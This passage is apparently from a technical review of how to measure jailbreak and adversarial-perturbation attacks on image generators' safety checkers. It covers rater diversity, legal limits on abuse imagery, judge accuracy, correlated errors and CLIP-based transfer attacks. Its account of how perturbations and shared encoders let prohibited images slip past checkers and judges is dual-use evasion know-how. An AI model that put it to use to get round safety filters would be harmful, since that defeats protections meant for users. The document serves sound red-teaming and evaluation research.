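Raters may also agree because they are alike. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) used DIVE, a dataset they built at Google, to study how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale of harm. The comments that Wang and colleagues analysed came from the same raters.

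Agreement was low, with a reliability of 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa. But the researchers had deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed, so the figure would be higher for a random sample.

The average differences between groups were modest. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with probability 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502.

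Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, which is closer to how most studies work. In each of three categories, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed. The gaps were largest for bias, where South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (out of 450) that raters outside their group passed. Trained raters who had labelled the images earlier also missed many bias cases that DIVE's raters found harmful, but they missed fewer explicit or violent images.

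Some groups of raters agreed unusually well among themselves. For example, agreement among Black raters aged 18 to 27 was nearly 1.4 times their agreement with everyone else. A study that recruited only from one such group would report a higher kappa but provide no more information about how other people see the images.

For attacks aimed at nudity, a mixed panel of about five raters is probably enough. For hateful or stereotyped images, the success rate may depend on who is on the panel, so researchers should recruit more widely and report results by group. However, the evidence for this comes from judgments of harm by raters who had also read the prompts, and Rastogi and colleagues can't separate the influence of the prompts from that of the images. Groups probably differ less when asked only what an image shows.

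### Protecting raters without biasing the labels

Rating studies expose people to violent and sexual images. Wang and colleagues found that fear was the most common emotion in raters' comments from DIVE, with 233 mentions, nearly half of them about violent content. Raters called some images disturbing or upsetting, and a few mentioned anxiety and effects on mental health. Only 16.8% of the ratings came with comments, and a third of the raters wrote none, so the counts don't show how common distress was. The comments also record reactions at the time, so they don't show whether raters suffered lasting harm.

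The usual measures for protecting raters from harmful images can make the labels less reliable. Qu and colleagues did all the labelling themselves so that nobody else had to see the images, which meant at least 25,864 judgments. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but researchers who rate images from their own attack have a stake in a high success rate and usually recognise the images, so they lose the benefits of blinding.

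Quaye and colleagues thought it would be unethical to make participants validate one another's submissions, so they hired professional raters and gave them access to tailored support. They acknowledge that these raters were probably less diverse than the participants.

In DIVE, raters first saw only the prompt and then chose whether to view or skip the image. The researchers also encouraged breaks and pointed raters to mental health resources. A study of perturbed images could not show the prompt first, because it would tell raters what to look for. It could instead show the same general warning before every image, including the harmless ones. Raters probably skip the most graphic images, so excluding skipped images would make the success rate too low. Another rater willing to view them should label them.

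Rating fewer images is a better way to limit raters' exposure than blurring them, which could hide what the perturbation did. A random sample of 300 images is often enough, though the number needed depends on how precisely the success rate must be estimated.

### Images that researchers may not make or view

Annotators can't legally rate some images, above all child sexual abuse imagery. The ethics board that approved *UnsafeBench* saw no ethical problem as long as annotators didn't see images that are illegal to view or own, such as child sexual abuse imagery.

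In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly possess sexually explicit images of real children, including pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Section 1466A covers obscene images of children, even if the child doesn't exist. Neither section contains a general exception for research.

UK law also covers computer-generated images that look like photographs. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such images even when testing a model's safety. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating them, punishable by up to five years in prison. People who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, but they have to prove it. The official text still marks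 the offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

The Act also lets ministers permit organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what a model can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, says testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse imagery online. The defence is for organisations that ministers have permitted, so a university group can't decide for itself that it qualifies.

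Some images of adults raise legal problems too. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter about the planned testing defence, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) listed extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images alongside child sexual abuse material. In October 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) set out new pornography offences for England and Wales, with guidance on possession and publication. Researchers therefore need to check the law for each category before they generate anything. Using synthetic people, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids making a sexual image of a real person without consent, but doesn't make all content lawful.

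Without authorisation, researchers can't measure a human-verified success rate for child sexual abuse imagery, and a paper that reports an average over all prohibited categories should state that it excludes this one. With image generation switched off, researchers can test whether the prompt filter refuses such requests, though this doesn't test the image checker. They can also test how perturbations affect the checker on lawful images of adult nudity, and separately how well an age classifier works on ordinary photographs of clothed people. Even with good results on both tests, a checker might still fail on the illegal imagery.

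An authorised organisation could come closer by running a developer's checker on images it lawfully holds and sharing only the counts. Its authorisation would also have to cover perturbing those images, because that would create new ones.

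## How accurate automated judges are on ordinary images

People can rate a few hundred images, but a large attack study may generate more than 100,000, so researchers usually have a model judge most or all of them. On unperturbed images, some common judges detect almost nine in ten prohibited pictures and others detect hardly any. Much of the difference comes from what their developers built them to detect. These rates are probably a best case for perturbed images, because perturbations can cause further errors.

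### What goes in and what comes out

NudeNet is a nudity detection tool that contains two programs. Its detector returns the regions of an image that show particular body parts, each with a confidence score. The researcher then chooses which body parts count and how high the score must be. Its classifier labels the whole image as explicit or not. Qu and colleagues, who tested the classifier for *UnsafeBench*, report that it was trained on about 160,000 automatically labelled images. If a paper mentions only "NudeNet", readers can't tell which program produced the results or what threshold applied.

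Q16 and the multi-headed classifier (the MHSC in Yang and colleagues' tests) both first convert the image into a vector with CLIP. Q16 compares that vector with two others, which represent morally positive and morally negative images, and returns whichever is closer. Its developers started with two sentences about an image being positive or negative, then adjusted the sentences' vectors to fit 2,941 labelled images of things like harm, inequality and degradation. The multi-headed classifier passes the CLIP vector to five small classifiers, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content. These five were trained on only 800 labelled images, all AI-generated.

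Researchers also reuse Stable Diffusion's safety checker as a judge. It compares the image's CLIP vector with stored vectors for sexual concepts and returns a yes or no based on thresholds its developers set.

Commercial moderation services take an image and return verdicts or scores for a fixed list of categories. In 2024, Qu and colleagues listed five categories for Google's service (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) but only two for Microsoft's (adult and racy).

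A vision-language model takes an image together with written instructions and answers in text. Evaluators can give it the exact policy they want to apply, which they can't do with the other types. But the wording matters. Qu and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, and scored the answers by F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of prohibited images that the judge flags, $FP$ the number of acceptable images it flags, and $FN$ the number of prohibited images it misses. A perfect judge scores 1. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only whether the image was safe or unsafe, 0.68 when given definitions of the prohibited content as well, and 0.71 when also told to forget its own definition.

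Evaluators also have to turn the judge's text answer into a label. Qu and colleagues trained a small language model to do this, and counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", reasoning that the image must have triggered the judge's safeguards. That is often a reasonable guess, but it produces a false alarm when the judge refuses to discuss a harmless image. Papers that use such judges should report how many refusals occurred and how they counted them.

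### Seven judges on the same generated images

For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin and colleagues generated images with ten models and had people check them, which left 5,439 prohibited images and 6,000 acceptable ones. They then ran seven judges on the whole set:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multi-headed classifier, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
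| Multi-headed classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in 2024, did far better than the rest, though it still missed about 740 prohibited images and flagged about 170 acceptable ones. LlavaGuard is also a vision-language model, and is specialised in image safety, but it missed more than half of the prohibited images, so model type alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's lead. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since, and an evaluator who uses one should measure its accuracy instead of assuming it matches GPT-4o's.

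The low scores are partly due to the mix of images in the test. The prohibited images came from a collection of prompts in nine categories, including disinformation, copyright infringement and harassment. Only 521 of its 3,750 prohibited prompts, or 14%, were sexual. If the images had the same mix, a judge that caught every sexual image and nothing else would have a sensitivity of about 14%. Microsoft's service, which Qu and colleagues describe as covering only adult and racy content, could therefore score 21.4% and still be good at detecting nudity. Jin and colleagues don't break the scores down by category, so their test doesn't show whether it is.

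Coverage doesn't fully explain the 4.0% sensitivity of OpenAI's service. In the tests by Alecci and colleagues, the service flagged 912 of 1,000 pornographic images before any editing. At that rate, the sexual images alone should have brought its sensitivity in this test to about 13%. Those images may have been milder than pornography, or the researchers may have called the service or read its output incorrectly. Either way, the 4.0% is poor evidence of how well the service detects explicit images.

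The false positive rates are probably too low to represent harmless images from an attack. Jin and colleagues selected the prompts for the acceptable images using a harmfulness score, so most of the pictures were probably plainly innocent. Harmless images from an attack often resemble prohibited content, such as a figure in a swimsuit or a splash of red paint, and a judge is more likely to flag those. The acceptable images in *UnsafeBench* are closer to this harder kind, because Qu and colleagues found them by searching for prohibited content. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the acceptable images collected for the hate category.

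### Where to set the threshold

A judge that misses many prohibited images may have too high a threshold for flagging images, or it may be unable to tell prohibited images from acceptable ones. AUROC helps to distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen prohibited image a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

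In Jin and colleagues' test, the multi-headed classifier had an AUROC of 0.87, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many of the prohibited images it missed, but with more false alarms. Microsoft's service had an AUROC of 0.70. It flagged only about 7 of the 6,000 acceptable images, which suggests its threshold was set to avoid blocking customers' harmless pictures. OpenAI's service had an AUROC of 0.504, so no threshold would have made it useful on this set.

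GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.92 isn't directly comparable. It equals the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity, as AUROC does when a judge answers only yes or no. An evaluator can't adjust a threshold on such answers, but can change the judge's instructions. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o screen written prompts instead of images, adding examples to its instructions cut the false positive rate from 54.8% to 28.7%, while sensitivity fell only from 90.8% to 86.7%.

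Researchers should not tune a judge's threshold or instructions on the attack images, because they could then choose whichever version gives the success rate they hoped for. Instead, they can tune on separate labelled images and fix the settings before running the attack.

### How accuracy varies by category

Qu and colleagues give F1 scores for each category, though for models that are now several years old. They scored each judge only on the categories that it covers, and a dash marks the rest:

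| Category | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's checker | Multi-headed | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – | 0.85 |
| Shocking | – | – | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Violence | – | – | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Political | – | – | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Self-harm | – | – | – | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

NudeNet had the lowest score on sexual images, although its developers built it only to detect nudity. Q16, which researchers often use as a general judge of inappropriate content, doesn't cover sexual images. Some apparent errors may come from disputable labels, since the three annotators agreed only moderately.

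On hateful images, Q16 beat GPT-4V even though it missed more of them (30.6% against 14.4%), because it wrongly flagged only 16.6% of the acceptable images, compared with GPT-4V's 42.5%. A company screening uploads may prefer GPT-4V's errors, but in an attack study, false alarms cause harmless released images to be reported as successful attacks. F1 doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, so papers should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

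Both judges also missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed swastika tattoos or a well-known antisemitic caricature. Because two judges can agree and both be wrong, comparing their verdicts with each other doesn't replace comparing them with human verdicts.

Accuracy also depends on whether the images come from the web or from an image generator. On sexual images, Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.83 on web pictures but 0.73 on AI-generated ones, and NudeNet fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The multi-headed classifier, which was trained on generated images, rose from 0.69 to 0.82. The scores may differ partly because people who use image generators often ask for artistic styles or for several pictures in a grid. When Qu and colleagues turned photographs into oil paintings or grids, three judges trained on real photographs generally made more mistakes as the style got stronger or the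 grid got finer. A judge's published accuracy on web photographs is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy on generated images.

An evaluator with enough labelled images can train a judge on a specific policy. Qu and colleagues trained judges on 80% of their dataset and tested them on the rest. A simple classifier on top of CLIP scored 0.86 and a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, scored 0.84, while GPT-4V scored 0.72. On five outside datasets, the CLIP classifier averaged 0.75, while the fine-tuned LLaVA scored 0.84 and GPT-4V scored 0.83. Much of the advantage from training therefore came from learning one team's definitions and one collection of images. This training is useful when the attack images resemble that collection and the study uses the same policy, but the advantage may not carry over to other studies.

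### What Adversarial Nibbler's participants got past the classifiers

The images in *Adversarial Nibbler*, the public competition described earlier, are a harder test because participants were looking for failures that ordinary testing misses. Quaye and colleagues compared two automated judges with professional raters, five of whom labelled each image. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 40% of the images the raters had marked unsafe and about 4% of those they had marked safe.

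The checker's sensitivity to unfiltered nudity could be much higher than 40%. The checker covers only sexual content, but the raters also marked images unsafe for violence, hate and stereotypes. The standard was also strict, because an image counted as safe only if at least three of the five raters called it safe. The competition also used image generators that already had some safety filtering, so the easiest images to catch may never have reached the participants. For an attack study, the low figure may still be more relevant, because attack images have also got past a filter.

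The other judge was a set of seven private classifiers, and an image counted as unsafe if any of them put the probability of harm above 50%. This caught 86% of the unsafe images and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. However, its sensitivity differed widely between types of harm:

| Type of harm (marked by at least 2 raters) | Images | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 805 | 99.5% |
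| Violent or graphic | 259 | 58.8% |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 12 | 30.0% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 21 | 23.5% |

The last two figures are based on very few images, since the classifiers caught only 3 of 10 unsafe images for hate and 4 of 17 for stereotypes. But the gap between sexual and violent images is large and based on many more. The overall 86% is high mainly because most of the images in the set were sexual. A study of gory images that quoted 86% as the judge's sensitivity would lead readers to expect it to miss about one image in seven, but it would probably miss about two in five.

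### One set of images, three success rates

These differences can decide which method a study finds most effective. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, compared four sets of prompts for testing image generators. People had written one set, and language models wrote the others with different kinds of guidance. Three judges then scored the images from each set, and the attack success rate was the share that a judge flagged as unsafe:

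| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Q16 | Stable Diffusion's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1% | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Language models given human-written prompts | 40.0% | 16.7% | 3.0% |
| Language models given attack strategies | 51.4% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Language models given both | 30.8% | 11.7% | 36.3% |

Attack strategies alone produced the most successful prompts according to NudeNet. The same prompts were the least successful according to Stable Diffusion's checker, with a success rate 34 times lower than under NudeNet. Human-written prompts were the most successful according to Q16. Each of the three judges had a different winner, so a paper using only one of them would have reported a clear winner that the other two didn't support.

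Q16 covers other content, so it would be expected to differ from NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's checker. Those two are both meant to detect sexual images, yet they disagreed about at least half of the pictures from the attack-strategy prompts. People didn't label these images, so it is unknown whether NudeNet flagged many harmless pictures or the checker missed many explicit ones.

Stable Diffusion's checker also gave odd results by category. For the prompts that came from both kinds of guidance, the researchers grouped the results by the type of harm in the original human-written prompt. The checker flagged 40.7% of the images in the bias group and 39.6% in the sexual group. A detector of sexual content should flag far more in the sexual group, unless the bias prompts also produced a lot of nudity. Q16 flagged 20.5% of the images in the violence group and 6.2% in the sexual group, which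 fits its design better.

Quaye and colleagues argue that the prompts made with both kinds of guidance performed most consistently, because they avoided the very low scores that Stable Diffusion's checker gave the other machine-written sets. This set's scores do differ less between the two nudity judges. But the set ranked last on both NudeNet and Q16, and without human labels, the similar scores could equally be due to the judges' errors. Having people rate even a hundred random images from each set would have shown which judge was more accurate.

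### Flagging an image if either judge does

Researchers often try to fill the gaps in coverage by running Q16 and NudeNet together and counting an image as unsafe if either flags it. This rule was already common when Qu and colleagues tested it and found an F1 of 0.665 on the categories the pair covers. It is still in use, for example by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) to evaluate a defence in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*.

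The combination catches at least as many prohibited images as either judge alone, but it also flags every acceptable image that either judge wrongly flags. If one judge wrongly flags 6% of acceptable images and the other 5%, the combination wrongly flags between 6% and 11%, depending on how often the two judges make the same mistakes.

False alarms add up further when a study generates several images per prompt. Xue and colleagues made ten, and one of their two measures counts a prompt as a success if the judges flag any of its images. Q16 alone wrongly flagged 6.35% of the acceptable images in Jin and colleagues' test. If such errors were independent, a prompt that produced ten harmless images would count as a success with probability

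$$1 - (1 - 0.0635)^{10} \approx 0.48$$

The real figure is probably lower, because images from one prompt look alike and a judge tends to get all or none of them wrong. Their other measure, the share of all individual images that the judges flag, doesn't grow with the number of images per prompt. For the unprotected generator FLUX.1 Dev, the two measures gave 54.0% and 24.7%.

### When GPT-4o and people agree

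Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge in their attack experiments and had annotators check the images it judged harmful. Their tables cover five attacks on seven image generators, with 400 prompts each. Based on the published rates, GPT-4o judged 657 images harmful, and the annotators confirmed 614 of them, or 93%. For one attack, Ring-A-Bell, they confirmed only 7 of 18. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge's false alarms can be concentrated in one method and distort comparisons between methods.

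This check can't reveal the harmful images that GPT-4o missed, which in the test on 11,439 images came to 14% of the prohibited ones.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with people on a different task, judging images that contain harmful writing, such as a whiteboard with instructions for fraud. GPT-4o extracted the text from each image, then received that text with the original request and decided whether the text was both harmful and relevant to the request. Three volunteers who had no part in designing the attack judged a random subset of the images by the same two criteria. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict on 92.5% of these images, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85.

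These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the subset was probably split fairly evenly between successes and failures. This makes the result more informative than the same agreement on a lopsided set. But Ying and colleagues don't give the size of the subset or say how many errors were misses and how many were false alarms. If half of the images were true successes, GPT-4o's sensitivity would be 85% if all the errors were misses, and its specificity would be 85% if they were all false alarms. The volunteers also saw the malicious requests, which may have led them and GPT-4o towards the same answers.

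Reading text is also easier to check than recognising nudity or violence. Anyone can compare the extracted words with the words in the picture. The judge then has to assess only text, which it can compare with the request. Nudity has no such intermediate result to check. A judge has to decide how much exposed skin is too much, whether a painting counts and whether a blurred shape is a body. With violence, the same red stain may be blood or paint, and the answer can depend on the rest of the scene. The 92.5% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees equally well with people about explicit or gory images. Researchers who use it for such images should compare its verdicts with human labels on a random sample of their own images, including some that it passed as safe.

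## Why a judge can fail on the same images that fooled the checker

An attack study runs its judge only on images that the safety checker released. The prohibited images among them aren't a random sample of prohibited images, because the checker has already misclassified them. A judge that detects 90% of prohibited images in an ordinary test may detect a much smaller share of these. Its ordinary accuracy applies to the study only if its errors are independent of the checker's.

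Independence here means independence given what an image truly shows. Let $T = 1$ if the image is truly prohibited and 0 if it is acceptable, $C = 1$ if the checker releases it, and $J = 1$ if the judge flags it. The errors are independent if

$$P(J = 1 \mid T = t,\ C = 1) = P(J = 1 \mid T = t,\ C = 0) \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1$$

The judge then flags the same share of the truly prohibited images that the checker released as of those it blocked. The same holds for acceptable images. The judge and the checker can still agree on most images because both are usually right.

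Suppose a checker wrongly releases 200 of 1,000 prohibited images, and two judges each miss 100 of the 1,000:

| | Missed among 200 released | Missed among 800 blocked | Sensitivity overall | Sensitivity on released images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with independent errors | 20 | 80 | 90% | 90% |
| Judge with overlapping errors | 80 | 20 | 90% | 60% |

An ordinary accuracy test can't show the difference between these judges, but in the attack study the first would find 180 of the 200 successes and the second only 120.

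The judge and the checker normally make some of the same mistakes even without an attack, since a small nude figure in a dark, crowded scene is hard for most classifiers. A perturbation can cause more shared mistakes by shifting the judge's output along with the checker's, or by degrading the image.

### Judges from different companies share mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't make its errors independent. The best measurements of this come from language models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine and found an average correlation of 0.391 between any two judges' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err on the same items. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

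$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Mixing stronger and weaker models helped more than mixing providers. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83 on one benchmark, though a higher number didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

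A judge that shares a safety checker's blind spots also makes the checker look safer than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar bias in language models, where a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring shared errors on the outputs that an optimised system actually produces, instead of inferring independence from model names or providers. That advice applies to image judges too, but the numbers from these studies don't, because none of them tested image judges.

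### One encoder under several classifiers

Image judges can also fail together because many of them rely on the same model, CLIP. *UnsafeBench* tested five conventional classifiers, and four of them use CLIP: Q16, the multi-headed classifier, Stable Diffusion's checker and a nudity detector from the data provider LAION. The fifth, NudeNet, uses a different network called Xception. LLaVA also uses CLIP to encode images.

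The following simplified calculation shows how one perturbation can change several verdicts. Suppose the checker and the judge each multiply the same CLIP vector $v$ by fixed weights, $w_c$ and $w_j$, to get a score for prohibited content, and that both weight vectors have length 1. If the perturbation moves $v$ a distance $d$ in the direction that lowers the checker's score fastest, the two scores change by

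$$\Delta s_c = -d, \qquad \Delta s_j = -d\,(w_c \cdot w_j) = -d\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If $\cos\theta = 0.6$, the judge's score falls 60% as far as the checker's. At 0 it doesn't change. Two classifiers that detect nudity from the same vector probably have similar weights, so the judge's score will tend to fall too. Whether its verdict changes depends on how far above its threshold the image started.

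In the extreme case, the researcher uses the checker itself as the judge, with the same threshold. The judge then classifies every image that got past the checker as safe, so the measured attack success rate is zero, however explicit the images are.

An attacker may not need to know which classifier uses the encoder's output. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* describes an attack on LAION's detector that used only its CLIP encoder. The researchers compared that detector with two of their own, and only the one whose encoder was trained to resist perturbations resisted the attack well. Because such an attack isn't tailored to one classifier, it may also work on a judge that uses the same encoder.

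CLIP exists in several separately trained versions, so two tools that both list CLIP may not share a vector space. Papers should give the exact version that the checker and the judge each use. Evaluators can't inspect the encoder of a closed model such as GPT-4o, so they have to test for shared errors instead.

### Attacks aimed at the judge itself

Qu and colleagues also measured how easily small changes fool each classifier. They took images that the classifier had labelled correctly, both safe and unsafe, and drew 500 of them at random, three times. No colour value could change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is under a third of the common 8/255 budget. They then added either random noise or a perturbation from one of three standard attack algorithms. The table gives the share of AI-generated images that each classifier still labelled correctly:

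| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 99.9% | 31.3% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Multi-headed classifier | 99.9% | 47.4% | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 99.9% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| LAION's detector | 99.9% | 45.1% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.9% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| LLaVA | 95.9% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 46.9% |

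On photographs from the web, PGD also left the five conventional classifiers with 0.2% or less, while the vision-language models LLaVA and InstructBLIP kept 71.2% and 47.2%.

The researchers computed each perturbation against the classifier they then tested, so these figures measure direct attacks on the judge, not transfer from another model. A researcher who attacks Stable Diffusion's checker and uses Q16 as the judge shouldn't expect Q16's accuracy to fall to 0.1%. That could happen if the attack used Q16's verdicts to choose its perturbations, so researchers should not use the judge at any stage of the attack.

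The random-noise column shows that changes of this size do little to lower a model's accuracy unless they are computed to fool it. A perturbation computed against an unrelated encoder might therefore affect a judge little more than noise does. So NudeNet could be a useful second judge even though it had the lowest average accuracy when attacked directly, but the test doesn't show whether it would be.

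LLaVA did better than the conventional classifiers despite using CLIP. This may be partly because the attack had to push a language model towards one particular answer, which may be harder than flipping a yes-or-no output. DeepFool hurt it more than PGD did, cutting its accuracy to 46–47% on both sets of images. After Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on their labelled images, it scored 92.6% under PGD on held-out *UnsafeBench* images and 88.6% on an outside set of AI-generated ones. They couldn't test GPT-4V because the attacks require access to the model's internals.

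Most of the classifiers were easier to fool on AI-generated images than on web photographs. They were also less confident about the generated images, so a smaller perturbation could change the classification. A study of image generators may therefore overestimate a classifier's robustness if it relies on figures measured on photographs.

### Attacks aimed at a different checker

Yang and colleagues report transfer rates in *MMA-Diffusion* because they also tested two checkers they hadn't attacked. Shi and colleagues point out that checkers of different designs have different representation spaces and safety boundaries, so a perturbation that fools one isn't guaranteed to fool another.

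| Checker in place | Success with one image per input | Success with four |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's (the one attacked) | 78.69% | 88.52% |
| Multi-headed classifier | 23.64% | 30.91% |
| Q16 | 15.45% | 20.00% |

The paper's text swaps the names of the last two, but its results table gives them in this order. Their four-image rates fit 17 and 11 successes out of 55 inputs, again not the reported 60.

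A checker used as a judge would miss the same images it failed to block. With one image per input, 23.64% of attempts produced an image that people found explicit but the multi-headed classifier released. Not every attempt produced an explicit image, so the classifier missed at least 23.64% of the explicit images. By the same reasoning, Q16 missed at least 15.45%.

It is unclear how many of these misses the perturbation caused. Yang and colleagues confirmed that Stable Diffusion's checker blocked the edited pictures without a perturbation, but they don't report the same check for the other two. The multi-headed classifier missed 46.5% of the unperturbed prohibited images in *JailbreakDiffBench*, so it could have missed about 24% here without any perturbation. That test covered many kinds of content, though, and the classifier is probably better at detecting nudity. Q16's result is even harder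 to interpret because Q16 doesn't cover sexual content. The results are compatible with anything from no transfer to substantial transfer.

### Judges that reward what the attack optimised

A shared encoder can also produce false successes. An attacker who perturbs an image so that it resembles a prohibited concept in CLIP's embedding space may get a high similarity score even though the image doesn't clearly show the concept. A judge that measures CLIP similarity, as in *Mirage*, can then count the image as a success.

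Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, report a likely example. They studied generators that accept a picture as a prompt, and perturbed harmless paintings so that the generator produced nudes. One version of the attack matched the painting's CLIP vector to that of the word "Nudity", while the other matched it to that of an existing nude picture. The table shows the share of output images that each judge flagged on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the generator gave the picture prompt more weight:

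| Weight of picture prompt | Word target: Stable Diffusion's checker | Word target: NudeNet | Picture target: Stable Diffusion's checker | Picture target: NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.7% | 11.8% | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.50 | 68.1% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 89.3% | 59.7% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| 1.00 | 93.5% | 55.7% | 95.3% | 81.4% |

At full weight, the two versions scored almost the same on the CLIP-based checker but 26 points apart on NudeNet. Chen, Dong and Xie observed that the word version tended to produce abstract, badly structured nudes, and that people also found it hard to make out exposed body parts in them. This suggests the CLIP-based checker scored the word version too high. The attack optimised only the input, but the generator builds its picture from the input's CLIP vector, so the output may well end up close to the same concept.

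The researchers didn't publish a count of human verdicts, so the true rate for the word version could lie between the two judges' figures or outside them. NudeNet also makes mistakes on badly drawn bodies.

### Blurry and distorted pictures

Poor image quality can link a judge's errors to the attack even when the judge and the checker share nothing. In the same study, false negative rates across five generators ranged from 4.4% to 14.4% for NudeNet and from 3.2% to 6.4% for Stable Diffusion's checker. NudeNet often failed when image quality was low or the body parts were small, while the checker tended to miss nudity in complex scenes.

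NudeNet's false positive rate was at most 0.8%, but the checker's reached 5.6% on one generator with poor-quality output, perhaps because the checker places abstract images close to its sensitive concepts. Poor image quality may therefore make NudeNet miss explicit images and the checker flag acceptable ones.

All of these rates are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 images per group. The paper doesn't identify who labelled the images. If the 250 include acceptable images, the judges missed a larger share of the explicit ones than the figures suggest.

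A judge that misses prohibited content can make a stronger attack look weaker. On another version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising the weight of the picture prompt from 0.75 to 1 reduced NudeNet's rate from 82.2% to 70.6%, while the checker's rate hardly changed (94.8% and 94.6%). An automatic measure of visual quality fell as the weight rose. Chen, Dong and Xie conclude that NudeNet was missing more nudity and so overstated the generator's safety, but there were no human labels, so the pictures may instead have shown less nudity.

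Yang and colleagues found the same ambiguity with text prompts. Their average success rate, as measured by three automated judges, was 83.4% on Stable Diffusion but 9.6% on a replica of DALL·E 2. They attribute the low rate mainly to the replica's poor images, which they say confused the judges. The images may equally have been too poor to show anything explicit, in which case the judges were right.

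### Testing the judge on matched pairs

An evaluator can test most directly whether a perturbation affects the judge by running the judge on the same images with and without it. The evaluator collects reference images and their perturbed versions, has people label both, and keeps only the pairs in which both versions show prohibited content. Pairs in which the perturbation erased the content are excluded because a changed verdict would be correct. Any difference in the judge's verdicts on the remaining pairs then comes from the perturbation, not from a difference in subject matter.

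With 200 such pairs, the results might look like this:

| | Judge flags perturbed version | Judge misses perturbed version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags reference | 150 | 30 |
| Judge misses reference | 4 | 16 |

The judge's sensitivity is 90% on the references (180 of 200) and 77% on the perturbed versions (154 of 200). Only the 34 pairs with different verdicts provide evidence about the perturbation. The judge flagged only the reference in 30 of these pairs and only the perturbed version in 4. If the perturbation had no effect, the pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6 times in a million. The evaluator should run the same test on acceptable images to see whether the perturbation causes false alarms.

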